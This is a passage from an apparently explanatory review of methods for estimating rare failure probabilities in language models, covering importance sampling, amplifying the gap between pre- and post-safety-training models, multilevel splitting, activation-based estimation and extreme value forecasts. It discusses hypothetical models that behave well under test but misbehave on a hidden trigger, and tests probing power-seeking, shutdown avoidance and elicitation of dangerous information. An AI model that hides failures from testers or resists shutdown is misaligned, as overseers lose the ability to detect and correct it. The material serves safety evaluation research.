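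In the main experiments, training ran for 300 rounds. In each round, the copy generated 128 texts, and the method adjusted a small set of added weights to raise the score. A penalty kept the copy close to the original, and the method increased this penalty when the importance weights became too uneven.

Penalising χ² directly works badly because the failures that contribute most to it are the ones the copy rarely produces, so a batch of 128 texts will usually contain none of them. Yang and colleagues instead penalised the copy for concentrating probability on particular texts, which do appear in the batch. They acknowledge that they cannot prove from the observed weights that the copy covers failures they have not seen.

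To check such small probabilities, the researchers mostly used events whose true frequency they could calculate, typically a chosen token appearing somewhere in the next 50. As the original model writes an ordinary text, it assigns that token a probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the 50 tokens end, then averaging the sums over many texts, gives the true probability even if the token never appears in any of them.

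The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Yang and colleagues measured how many samples it took for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the trained copy needed about 1,100 samples on average, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Even counting the computation used for training, the trained copy reduced total computation for such events by an average factor of more than 800 at every text length tested.

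The savings in computation were smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the best saving was 11-fold after accounting for training. For common events, training takes more computation than it saves. One event that required three tokens in a fixed order had a probability of 0.26%, and estimating it this way took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

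Dorman and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need an altered copy of the model. It cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model rewrite the ending, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours unusual texts. They used it to study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their token events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events with probability below about 10^-5, because small edits seldom lead from an ordinary text to a very rare one.

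### Undoing the safety training

Developers often make a failure rare by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. They then have both the earlier model and the safer one, and the difference between them indicates how to make the failure common again. Reichherzer and colleagues use this difference in ALE.

At each token, ALE starts from the earlier model's log-probabilities and adds α times the difference between the earlier model's and the safer one's. Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values move past the earlier model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning cut the odds of an insecure token from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, an α of 1 would raise them to one in 100, and an α of 2 to one in 10.

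The next step is to decide how far to amplify. Too little amplification leaves failures scarce, while too much makes nearly every answer fail, so the failure rate provides little information about the original. ALE chooses the amount by measuring how far the amplified model's answers have moved from the earlier model's, using samples that nobody has to check for failures.

ALE then takes one batch of about 1,000 answers at the chosen setting and checks them all. The batch gives the failure rate, and the token probabilities of the failures show how quickly that rate is changing with α. The method extends this trend back to the model of interest in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

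ln(target rate) ≈ ln(amplified rate) − slope × distance.

In the test that compares two secret codes, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, which is 5.5 steps from the safer model. Over that distance, an error of 0.3 in the slope would change the estimate about fivefold, and the line may also bend. Reichherzer and colleagues admit that the success of their first, hand-fitted line was partly luck.

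Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same amplified answers by importance sampling, and in some real cases this missed failures. On one coding task, direct sampling had found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 × 10^-4, but none of these appeared among the amplified failures. The importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. A separate version that used extra labelled samples to choose how far to amplify gave 1.6%. The estimate from ALE's straight line was 131% of the true rate.

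On another task, a rare failure appeared by chance in the amplified batch and pushed the importance sampling estimate to 11 times the true rate, much as the footer error would. But when the amplified batch included nearly all the ways of failing, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and on one such target ALE's line was five times too high. An auditor without direct counts would not know which method to believe, because Reichherzer and colleagues needed those counts to measure how many forms of failure they had covered. A large gap between the two estimates is at least a warning that one of them is wrong.

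### A chain of likelier events

Multilevel splitting makes rare failures common without altering the model. It breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each of which is fairly likely once the step before it has happened. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which traces the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, applied it to neural networks. If an answer's severity must pass levels 1, 2 and 3 before it counts as a failure, then

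*p* = *P*(level 1) × *P*(level 2 | level 1) × *P*(level 3 | level 2) × *P*(failure | level 3).

If a failure requires four steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the steps before it, the failure has a probability of one in 10,000, and a thousand samples per step are plenty to estimate each step's probability.

Eshra and colleagues built a system called RARETRAP around this idea. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. A fixed rule turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small open model. RARETRAP sends 1,000 prompts made this way to the model and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. It then slightly changes the numbers behind those prompts to get related ones, rejecting any change whose answer falls below the current severity threshold, until it again has 1,000 samples. It repeats this process until enough answers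 reach the target severity.

In one test, the failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of answers in the first set had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds, also set at the top tenth, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of answers in the final set reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10^-4. This estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of direct samples would have contained about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%, and in nearly all of these failures the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

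These figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or for checking whether a fix has worked, than for estimating how often users see a failure. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence." The prompts come from a mathematical rule and need not resemble anything a person would ask, so the figure for GPT-5.4 does not mean that one in 75 of its users gets an empty reply. One open model, Phi-4-reasoning, exceeded the limit on all 200 of its first prompts. The estimate for repetitive answers from Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5% to 0.09% when a different small model supplied the vocabulary.

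The researchers compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases and found that the results agreed closely. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

Splitting can also miss failures because it keeps only the prompts whose results look most severe at each stage. It would discard a prompt that gets a short answer even if a tiny change to that prompt would produce a runaway answer. It also needs a measure of progress toward failure. Answer length works for runaway answers, but a payment either reaches the right party or doesn't, so testers would have to find a substitute, such as the probability that the agent assigns to a wrong account number.

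A model's internal activations may provide a measure of how close a half-written answer is to a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses them to identify answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and spends more samples on those. All the text still comes from the original model, so there is no need to train or steer a copy. The paper reports better efficiency than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to inputs instead of answers. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had earlier applied importance sampling to inputs, and compared it with methods that don't need to find a failure.

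### Judges, definitions and longer tasks

Like the certificates, these estimates depend on a judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will stay near 10^-4 even if the model never fails. Angell and colleagues used a small language model to grade harm, and note that a capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge misses. Simple programs can check whether a text contains a certain token or whether code passes a security test, but they can recognise few catastrophes.

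Testers must also specify the failure in advance. Amplified samples can reveal unexpected ways for that failure to happen, such as an agent taking an account number from an email footer. But testers who amplify misdirected payments are unlikely to discover that the agent also leaks customer lists.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models, partly because checking an estimate of a very rare event takes many samples, even when the event is just a single token. Importance sampling also requires token probabilities, and steering or retraining requires the model's weights. Developers have both, but outside auditors of commercial models often have neither. RARETRAP doesn't require this access, but its tests covered only overlong and repetitive answers.

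Finally, nearly all the tests involved one answer to one prompt. Angell and colleagues give a formula for whole conversations, which multiplies the weights from every turn and requires a simulated user. An agent working through a difficult invoice might write 50,000 tokens. If the copy gave each token a probability just 0.1% below the original's, the weight would be about 5 × 10^21, and an estimate based on such weights would be useless. Switching back to the original model after the first few tokens would keep the weight manageable, but it would help only with failures that begin that early.

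## Can a failure's probability be estimated without finding an example?

Importance sampling and splitting can't estimate how often a failure happens until they have produced it at least once, and some failures may be practically impossible to produce in a test. Suppose the payment agent pays every invoice correctly until it infers that the year is 2032, and from then on sends all the money to one account. The 2032 trigger comes from Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). Testers could put later dates on their invoices, but a capable model might detect the test from other details that didn't fit.

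The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, argued for tail estimation in September 2024 with such models in mind. The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that cause a failure and trains the model to handle them correctly. This does nothing about failures the team can't find. But a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it will probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, even if only once in many billions of tests. Its failure probability on test inputs is then slightly higher than a harmless model's, and a good enough estimate would reveal the difference before anyone had seen the model fail.

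Hilton described how this might work. Testers who can't write a convincing document from 2032 could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible combinations would convince the model. An algorithm could look for the neurons that check these details and estimate the chance that they all fire together, as with the twenty internal features in the group's earlier example. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

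### Finding and estimating are different problems

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a standard hash function, SHA-256, to show that a failure's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an example is infeasible. A hash function quickly turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the bits to a text.

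Suppose the payment agent misdirects a payment whenever the hash of the invoice begins with 128 zero bits. Finding such an invoice would take about 3.4 × 10^38 attempts on average, which is far beyond any computer. But if each bit behaves like an independent fair coin toss, the failure probability is 2^-128, or about 2.9 × 10^-39. Anyone who can read the rule can calculate this without testing any invoices.

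The calculation assumes that the bits behave like coin tosses, though nobody has proved this. It relies on what the Alignment Research Center calls the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

The estimate also applies only to invoices that nobody chose with the hash in mind. A dishonest programmer could write an invoice first and then make its exact hash the trigger. The probability that an ordinary invoice triggers the failure would be even lower, about 2^-256, but the programmer could cause the failure at will.

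### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random inputs, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and jumbled computer code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with failure probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

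They found the true probabilities by running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then gave each estimation method a budget of 2^16 (65,536) model calls. An event with a probability of 10^-7 would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in that many direct samples.

Their main method for doing without examples is called quadratic logit decomposition. It uses the model's final activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It has five steps:

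1. Run *n* random inputs through the model and record the final activations for each.
2. Change the coordinates so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Find the point closest to the average at which the target token would get the highest score, and take the direction from the average to that point.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part *a* along that direction and a part *b* containing everything else.
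5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, which gives *n*² synthetic activations, and work out the share in which the target token gets the highest score.

With 65,536 inputs, the last step covers about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of inputs used to calculate the true probabilities. For any given *b*, the values of *a* for which the target token scores highest form one unbroken range, so the computer can sort the *a*'s and count how many fall inside it instead of checking every combination.

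The method works only if *a* and *b* are close to independent. Suppose a payment goes astray when the agent misreads both the supplier's name and the account number. In 10,000 test invoices, it misreads the name ten times and the account number ten times, but never both on the same invoice. Pairing every name reading with every account reading gives an estimate of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if blurry scans cause both errors, they will coincide more often than that. By the rule of three, finding no double error in 10,000 invoices gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate.

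Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

Quadratic logit decomposition did better than direct sampling, but two forms of importance sampling did better still. Both searched for inputs that produced the target, using the model's gradients to estimate how changing an input token would affect the target's score. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely improved on giving the same estimate every time.

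This was a poor start for the Alignment Research Center's programme, since the method it inspired performed worse than the kind it was meant to replace. However, the experiment did not test the failures that concern the group most. Every target token had turned up in 4.3 billion random inputs, so none was as hard to find as an invoice with a particular hash.

Wu and Hilton also continued because training a model to lower an estimate based on activations might prevent even failures that nobody has found. Training it to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since the model is trained on the failures that the search found.

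### How to score an estimate

To compare methods, researchers need a rule for how bad each error is. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, then

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate a hundred times too low has a loss of 94, compared with 3.6 for one a hundred times too high. Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

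Parulekar and Liu pointed out in July 2026 that an auditor wouldn't know the true probabilities. They proposed a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates, along with a new estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. The estimator fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the whitened activations. Its levels are based on how close the target token is to getting the highest score.

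Parulekar and Liu used the same models and input distributions as Wu and Hilton. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, their splitting method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition had lower loss than splitting. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which protects it from the heavier penalty. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens.

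The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Suppose one always gives ten times the true probability, while the other is exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half. Under squared error in the base-10 logarithm, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, the first scores 1 and the second 0.5, so the second is better. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the first is better, with a score of 1.4 against about 3.3.

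Choosing a loss is therefore a safety decision. A firm deciding whether to let the agent make payments unsupervised may prefer an estimator that errs on the high side, because an underestimate could lead the firm to release an agent that loses customers' money. A developer with fifty suspected faults and time to fix five needs to know which are most common, and inflated estimates could lead it to fix the wrong ones.

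The choice of loss also affects what an uncertain estimator should report. Suppose someone thinks the agent's failure probability is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9. Reporting the average, about 5 × 10^-6 or five misdirected payments a day, minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Under squared error in the logarithm, the best report is 10^-7, or one misdirected payment every ten days.

The smallest true probabilities in these comparisons are uncertain. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears about four times in 2^32 inputs, so its measured rate has a typical error of about 48%.

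### Competing with sampling

After the 2024 experiment, the Alignment Research Center turned to simpler networks and a more general question. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that a "mechanistic" method can estimate anything about a network that random sampling can, at least as accurately and with about the same amount of computation, if the method is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

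The group has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main requirement is that the method never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic method that started from an estimate of 0 and had no explanation for the results would count those hundred outputs but keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs.

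The explanation is data for an algorithm to use, and it can be about as large as the network and make no sense to a person. The group hopes to build it while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself.

A method that only matched sampling wouldn't help with rare failures, but the group expects to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need around 10^18 inputs to find one catastrophe, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million inputs in total.

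The main result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its method estimates the network's average output without running any inputs through it, by calculating how each layer changes the distribution's mean, its variances and correlations, and finer measures of how far it departs from a bell curve.

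They proved that, when the number of layers is fixed and the required precision is high enough, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used the more common ReLU.

The method did particularly well on rare events. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer would exceed a threshold. They used about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples would take. With that many samples, direct sampling does worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1.8 × 10^-4. The method's typical error was under 30% at probabilities of around 2 × 10^-6, and it beat every alternative they tried at probabilities down to about 2 × 10^-8.

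The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. When estimating average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

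### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody has shown the presumption of independence to be safe for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center gave a counterexample in its own 2024 essay. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that models one layer at a time could treat them as independent coin tosses and put the chance of a match at 50%. If a mismatch were the catastrophe, the method would estimate a 50% chance of something that can't happen.

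The group replies with the conjecture that when a presumption fails, there is a reason, and an estimator given that reason can correct itself. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme in 2026, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

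Finding the reason could also be very hard. Accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. Most cryptographers also think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. The group proposes to watch training and record structure as it forms. Training produced the behaviour with a limited amount of computation, so the group hopes a similar amount will be enough to explain it.

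Some dependence is in the inputs themselves, so even a perfect understanding of the agent wouldn't reveal it. If new suppliers tend to send blurry scans, estimators can learn that only from real invoices. The 2026 account accepts that the inputs will have to be sampled. It argues that this is safer than sampling the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, and nothing has shaped the invoices that way. The group has spent little time on this problem.

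Another objection is that these methods need a formal definition of the catastrophe. A misdirected payment is easy to define, since a program can compare the payee with the name on the invoice, but "large-scale harm" is not. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model check each action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. The stronger model might still deceive the checker. The checker might also raise false alarms about harmless models more often than a deceptive model misbehaves, in which case the estimates wouldn't distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones.

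Wu and Hilton reply that a formal definition can be loose. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The Alignment Research Center adds that a checker doesn't have to be reliable. Even if it had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of catching a deception, a good enough estimator could detect that chance, and developers could train against it. The group considers estimation the harder problem and has put little work into building checkers.

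Nobody has shown that any of these methods work on large models. Parulekar and Liu say their results may not hold at modern scale, and all their evidence, like Wu and Hilton's, concerns single tokens from models with at most four layers. Even tiny trained networks are difficult to explain fully, and the Alignment Research Center offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a set of challenging test cases.

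Hilton acknowledged in his talk that no one has yet demonstrated the matching sampling principle for realistic language models. The group began with random networks because a trained model contains a great deal of structure that a mechanistic method has to find and use. When a listener objected that real catastrophes would involve long interactions, Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle a model that writes at length, runs programs and reads the results, a prospect he called "scarily ambitious".

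## How far can extreme value theory extend a forecast beyond the data?

To apply extreme value theory, analysts take the largest values in a sample, measure how quickly values become less frequent as they get larger, and extend that pattern to values nobody has observed. They don't need to understand the model's internals.

The classic use of extreme value theory is flood defence. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, Dutch engineers designed their most important sea defences for a water level expected about once in 10,000 years, although they had at most about a century of reliable records.

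To apply extreme value theory to an AI system, testers need a number that shows how close each test came to failure. For an agent that pays invoices, this could be an invoice's query-level risk, the chance that the agent misdirects that payment. Testers might measure this risk for 1,000 invoices, see no serious errors, and then try to estimate the highest risk among a million invoices.

### Two theorems about extremes

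The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the largest value in a big sample. Let *M_n* be the largest of *n* independent observations from the same distribution. *M_n* tends to rise with *n*, so statisticians rescale it by subtracting a number *b_n* and dividing by a positive number *a_n*. Suppose that, for some choice of these numbers, the rescaled maximum settles into a fixed distribution that isn't concentrated on a single value. Then, apart from a shift and a change of units, that distribution must have this form:

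P[(*M_n* − *b_n*)/*a_n* ≤ *x*] → exp[−(1 + ξ*x*)^(−1/ξ)].

The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, which tend towards a bell curve for a wide range of underlying distributions.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes all the values above a high threshold *u*, and applies under the same conditions. As *u* approaches the top of the distribution's range,

P(*X* − *u* > *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

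The left side is the chance that a value above the threshold *u* exceeds it by more than *y*. The scale σ depends on the threshold, and the shape parameter ξ is the same in both theorems. When ξ is 0, the right sides become exp(−e^(−*x*)) and e^(−*y*/σ). Multiplying the second formula by the share of observations above *u* gives the probability of exceeding any higher level, including one far beyond the data.

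These conditions are mild, and a large majority of well-known distributions meet them (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). One exception is the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts such as the number of errors in a day. Its maximum can take only whole-number values, and no rescaling makes the distribution of that maximum converge to a non-trivial limit as the sample grows.

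However, both theorems describe a limit. They guarantee that the formula becomes accurate as the threshold rises or the sample grows, but not that it is accurate at any particular threshold or sample size.

### What the shape parameter does

If ξ is 0, the tail is roughly exponential, so each equal step further out divides the probability by about the same factor. This type, which statisticians call Gumbel, includes bell curves.

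If ξ is positive, the distribution is of the Fréchet type, with a heavy tail that follows a power law. Each doubling of the distance into the tail divides the probability by about the same number, which is four when ξ = 0.5. When ξ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite average.

If ξ is negative (the Weibull type), the values have an upper limit σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

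Small differences in ξ matter enormously far from the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 observations exceed a threshold, and σ is 1. The chance that a new observation exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is 0.05 × (1 + ξ*y*)^(−1/ξ), which gives:

| ξ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 5 | Chance of exceeding it by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-19 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 × 10^-3 | 8.5 × 10^-7 |
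| 0.5 | 4.1 × 10^-3 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |

The largest of the 50 would typically be about 4 above the threshold if ξ is 0, 6 if ξ is 0.2 and 12 if ξ is 0.5. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 12 at a distance of 5, which is close to the data, and by a factor of more than 10^14 at a distance of 40.

The data are not enough to tell which row is right. With *k* values above the threshold, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√*k*. For an estimate of 0.2 from 50 values, that is 1.2/√50, or about 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.53. At the lower end of the interval, no value can exceed the threshold by as much as 8, so an excess of 40 is impossible. At the upper end, an excess of 40 has a probability of about one in 7,000. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 576 values above the threshold, or some 11,500 observations in total.

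### Thresholds, clusters and mixtures

Analysts also have to choose the threshold. A high threshold leaves few values. With only the top ten values, the standard error in the example rises to 0.38. A low threshold provides more values, but many are ordinary ones that the limiting formula doesn't describe. Engelke and colleagues call this a trade-off between bias and variance.

A low threshold can mislead, even with data that follow a bell curve. The true ξ is 0, but the top 5% of a bell curve still thins out faster than an exponential tail, so a fit to those values tends to give a negative ξ, which implies a maximum that doesn't exist. Analysts often try several thresholds and look for a range where the estimate of ξ is stable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong about values beyond the sample.

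Dependence reduces the information in the sample, as it did when the payment agent's errors came from network failures. One storm can keep a river high for five days, so five daily readings above the threshold may come from one flood. If the 50 high values came from ten such storms, the standard error would again be closer to 0.38 than to 0.17. Hydrologists therefore keep only the highest reading from each storm. Versions of the theorems cover dependent data if the dependence fades quickly enough over time.

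Mixed populations are harder to handle, because the sample may contain no events from the population that matters. Suppose a river usually floods when snow melts, but rare hurricanes cause much larger floods. Decades of snowmelt floods could fit the formula perfectly and still provide no information about hurricane floods.

The chance of missing such a population is easy to calculate. If a kind of input makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that it is absent from *m* tests but present among *n* later uses is

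(1 − ε)^*m* × [1 − (1 − ε)^*n*].

Suppose one invoice in 10,000 has a layout that confuses the payment agent. If the agent is tested on 1,000 invoices and then processes 100,000 real ones, there is a 90% chance that the layout will be absent from the test but appear in use. The theorems still apply to the mixture of ordinary and confusing invoices, but only at thresholds so high that the confusing invoices make up the tail, and a test that missed the layout contains none of them.

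### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues applied extreme value theory to language models in February 2025. They began with the query-level risk of each test query, which they called its elicitation probability. If *p* now stands for the risk of one query, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Risks of one in a million, 1% and 90% have scores of about −2.6, −1.5 and 2.3. The score has no upper limit, even though *p* can't exceed 1, and it spreads out risks that would all look like zero on an ordinary scale.

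Jones and colleagues assumed that the scores have an exponential tail, so that ξ is 0. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm should then fall in a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, the score that one query in *n* should exceed. This score converts back into a risk.

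On this line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the tenth-highest risk among 1,000 invoices is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-5. Their values of −ln *p* are 13.8 and 11.5, so the factor is 11.5/13.8, or about 0.83. Extending a line through just these two points by two more factors of ten gives 11.5 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 8.0. The forecast risk for the riskiest of 100,000 invoices is e^(−8.0), or about 3.4 × 10^-4.

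If the highest risk had been 2 × 10^-5, the forecast would have been nearly four times as high. Using ten scores instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

They expect ξ to be 0 partly by analogy with training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the models' average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Taking the riskiest of more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The theorem on maxima allows any value of ξ, so it can't settle the question. The value of ξ also depends on which score is used. If ψ has an exponential tail, then e^ψ has a heavy one, although both rank the queries in the same order.

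The same line provides forecasts of three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest query-level risk among *n* queries. The forecast is the risk that one query in *n* should exceed.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The forecast comes from finding where the line reaches that level.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once. Jones and colleagues simulated it by drawing ordinary risks from the test results and extreme ones from the line.

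### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. They used a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing, and had it write 100,000 queries for each one, meant to draw out dangerous information. They measured the risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. Each test used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

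The risk measurements mostly used the probability that the model would output one specific sentence, written in advance, that contained the harmful information. Calculating this probability takes little compute because it needs only a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way the model could give the same information.

The line, which relies on the riskiest queries, was compared with a log-normal baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies on typical queries. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

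| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.84 to 0.76 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The ranges for behaviour frequency show how the results changed as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000. The larger test improved the fitted line's forecasts but made the baseline's worse. The behaviour-frequency forecasts used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, and covered only cases where the fraction of queries above the chosen threshold was less than one divided by the number of test queries. The figures for aggregate risk come from tests of 1,000 queries.

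The line's forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. These are good results for such a small sample, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three powers of ten on average.

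The line also needed a reasonably large test to beat the baseline. When it was used to predict the worst of 10,000 queries from a test of 100, its error was 2.15, slightly above the baseline's 2.10. With a test of 1,000 queries, its error was 1.29 and the baseline's was 2.03.

The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line tended to overestimate the risk.

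In a smaller test that didn't depend on a fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the worst risk rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the line predicted this three times out of four. But the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries, and risks near 50% leave little room for error on a logarithmic scale, since the truth can't be more than twice a forecast of 50%.

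The same caution applies to their test of misaligned actions. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. For behaviour frequency, where the true values can be tiny, the error was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. A model's choice between two listed options is also weak evidence of what an agent would do without a list.

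None of the forecasts covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test, because checking a longer one would have required millions or billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but they haven't shown that it does. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so the forecasts don't account for attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it.

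### Testing the line on real prompts

The queries in the misuse tests were less varied than those of real users. For each topic, one model wrote all the queries from one set of instructions, so a rare and very different kind of query was unlikely to appear.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same method on 85,601 real chatbot prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with different prompts.

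The line was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the typical true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

These figures come from tests of only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample, too large a share to be much of a tail. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries. But Schwarzer and Niekum also show a case in which they used the top 50 scores from 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example for its large error, but it shows that a forecast can fail badly even when it extends to fewer than ten times as many prompts.

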